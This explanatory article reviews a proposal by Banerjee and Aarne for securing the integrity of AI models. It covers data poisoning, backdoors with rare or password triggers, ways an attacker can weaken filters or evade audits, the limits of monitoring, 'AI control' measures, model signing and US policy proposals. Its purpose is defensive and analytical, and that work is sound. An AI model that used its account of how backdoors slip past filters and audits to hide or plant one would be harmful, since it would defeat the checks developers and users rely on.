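An attacker can also weaken the filter. Banerjee and Aarne suggest detecting this by planting known bad samples and checking that the filter still rejects them. If a weakened filter catches only 95 percent of such samples, the chance that it catches all of 100 planted ones is less than 1 percent. The test won't detect the tampering if the attacker has made an exception for one kind of poison and none of the planted samples are of that kind.

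### Searching the training data for triggers

Random tests will probably miss a backdoor with a rare trigger, but the trigger may be in the training data. Banerjee proposes running the whole dataset through the finished model and watching for bad behaviour, which could reveal both the backdoor and its trigger. This works only if the developer has protected the data from tampering, because an attacker could otherwise delete the poisoned documents after training.

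The search would be expensive. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about a third as much computing to read a text as to train on it. If the computing for a training run cost $500 million, reading all the data again would cost about $167 million, and having the model write replies would add to that.

Running a random 1 percent sample through the model could be much cheaper, at about $1.7 million. If 250 documents in the dataset are poisoned, the chance that the sample misses them all is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8 percent, so the developer would have a 92 percent chance of including at least one. That would expose the backdoor only if a single document can trigger it and the developer recognises the result.

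Even a full search would miss some backdoors. A model can learn to react to a trigger that never appears in its training data, as in the Terminator experiment. Hu and colleagues' backdoor barely showed until the model had learned the format of requests to agents, so a developer might have to present each document in several formats. Banerjee notes that the developer may also need to know what behaviour to look for, though he thinks only a few kinds of backdoor are truly dangerous.

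### What an audit of the finished model can establish

An audit can find a backdoor in a model, but it cannot prove that there is none. Auditors who only send requests and read the answers can estimate an upper limit on how often the model behaves badly in ordinary use. If 30,000 random requests produce no bad behaviour, they can be about 95 percent confident that it occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 similar requests. This does not rule out a backdoor triggered by a password that only the attacker will ever type.

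Banerjee and Aarne report that examining a model's weights and internal activity can often reveal backdoors that questioning the model misses. But the evidence they cite comes from backdoors that researchers had planted, and an attacker can design a backdoor to evade these methods. Banerjee and Aarne recommend auditing every checkpoint as well as the final model, and giving auditors the training data. This would help narrow down when a problem began, though each audit of a very large model is expensive.

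Monitoring a model after release has similar limits. The NSA advises that gradual changes in a model's performance probably come from changes in its input data, while abrupt ones are more likely to indicate an attack. Watching for abrupt changes may help detect sabotage, but a backdoor causes no change until someone uses the trigger.

Because no audit can completely rule out that a model has been compromised, Banerjee and Aarne also recommend "AI control", which means using a model in ways that are safe even if it has been. Developers can run it in an isolated environment, limit the tasks it may do and have people review sensitive actions. Users can also check one company's model against another's. This works best against attacks that require breaking into a particular company, since models trained on the same poisoned web pages might share a backdoor.

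### How many publishers sign their models

The tools for signing models are fairly new. In April 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues) announced free software that can sign models of any size and format. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind the software, says it has built signing into Kaggle, Google's platform for sharing models and data.

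These examples do not show how many models have signatures or how many users check the signatures. Microsoft and NVIDIA's advice on unsigned models suggests that such models are still common. Ordinary software gives a rough comparison, since programmers have long been able to sign their changes to shared code. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) examined 5.87 billion such changes and found signatures on 17.59 percent. Signing each small change is more tedious than signing a finished model, so the rate for models could eventually be much higher.

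Platforms could probably increase the use of signatures by requiring them. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which studied Hugging Face and three software platforms, found that mandates increased the number of signatures and that dedicated tools improved their quality. But a mandate would burden hobbyists, and signatures would not make a platform safer if nobody checked them.

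### Whether integrity still lacks a framework

RAND has a framework for protecting weights from theft, but Banerjee and Aarne claim that there is no equivalent for integrity. They say that nothing maps the threats to integrity, defines security levels or gives concrete guidance.

The last part of this claim was already too strong when they made it in 2026. The NSA had published detailed advice on protecting training data in May 2025, and CoSAI had explained that September where to sign and verify models. CoSAI also defined three levels of maturity. At the first level, a producer signs the model. At the second, signatures also link the model to the earlier models and data it came from. At the third, signed records describe how the producer made the model, and software can automatically reject models that break an organisation's rules.

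*AI Supply Chain Security* (Campbell, 2026), which has not been peer reviewed, proposes a maturity model for provenance records and quantum-resistant signatures. Microsoft and NVIDIA's October paper sorts the risks of open models into five categories and 30 types, but these range from bias to data protection.

None of these does quite what RAND's levels do. CoSAI's levels describe how much a producer records, not which attackers the protection should stop. A developer could reach the highest level and still not know whether its training data was safe from a foreign intelligence agency. The main part of Banerjee and Aarne's claim therefore still seems right. There is plenty of advice on protecting integrity, but apparently no published scale covers data, training and service and also grades protection by the strength of the attacker.

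### Four proposals for the US government

Banerjee and Aarne propose filling this gap with voluntary standards from NIST. The standards would have three levels, corresponding to RAND's SL3, SL4 and SL5, and each would cover both theft and alteration. Companies could choose the level that suited their risks, and government agencies could require a particular level from their suppliers. Companies could ignore a voluntary standard, though those that want government contracts would have a reason to follow it. It would also be harder to set goals at each level for preventing alteration than for preventing theft, because a developer can measure how much data leaves its network, but nobody knows how to measure how much poisoned data remains in a trillion-token dataset.

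They also want the government to organise mock attacks on AI developers, in which intelligence agencies would try to break into the companies' systems and private specialists would try to poison models. The precedent is Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which an NSA team using only publicly available tools exposed serious weaknesses in American military networks. One or two companies would volunteer at first, and by the third year the exercises could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts.

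Banerjee and Aarne see problems with this themselves. The poisoning teams would attack test systems, since damaging a real training run could waste millions of dollars, but the test systems may not be realistic enough. They also do not know how to test poisoning of the main training run, because later training might remove the effect. Their plan to classify the results would hide the findings from attackers, but also from customers and most researchers. They do not discuss a further objection, which is that the exercises would teach American intelligence agencies how to break into the developers. Foreign customers might reasonably worry about that, since the United States has probably used secret alteration itself.

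Their third idea is a centre where developers, cloud companies and security agencies share information about attacks. The White House's AI Action Plan already calls for one, but Banerjee and Aarne say that the planned centre would serve industries that use AI and leave out the companies that develop it. They want a legal guarantee that sharing details of poisoning attacks will not break competition law. Developers might still withhold information, because a useful warning about poisoned data could reveal a company's data sources and filtering methods. A detailed description of a working attack would also be valuable to anyone who stole it from the centre.

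Finally, Banerjee and Aarne propose hiring three research managers at agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. One would work on detecting hidden changes in models, one on secure infrastructure and one on AI control. This may be the easiest proposal to carry out, and it could help develop the necessary methods, many of which do not yet exist. But research programmes can take years, while developers release new models every few months. To attract good people, Banerjee and Aarne would let managers work one or two days a week and keep their main jobs. Some of those jobs could be at the AI companies whose models the research would check, so the agencies would need strict rules on conflicts of interest.
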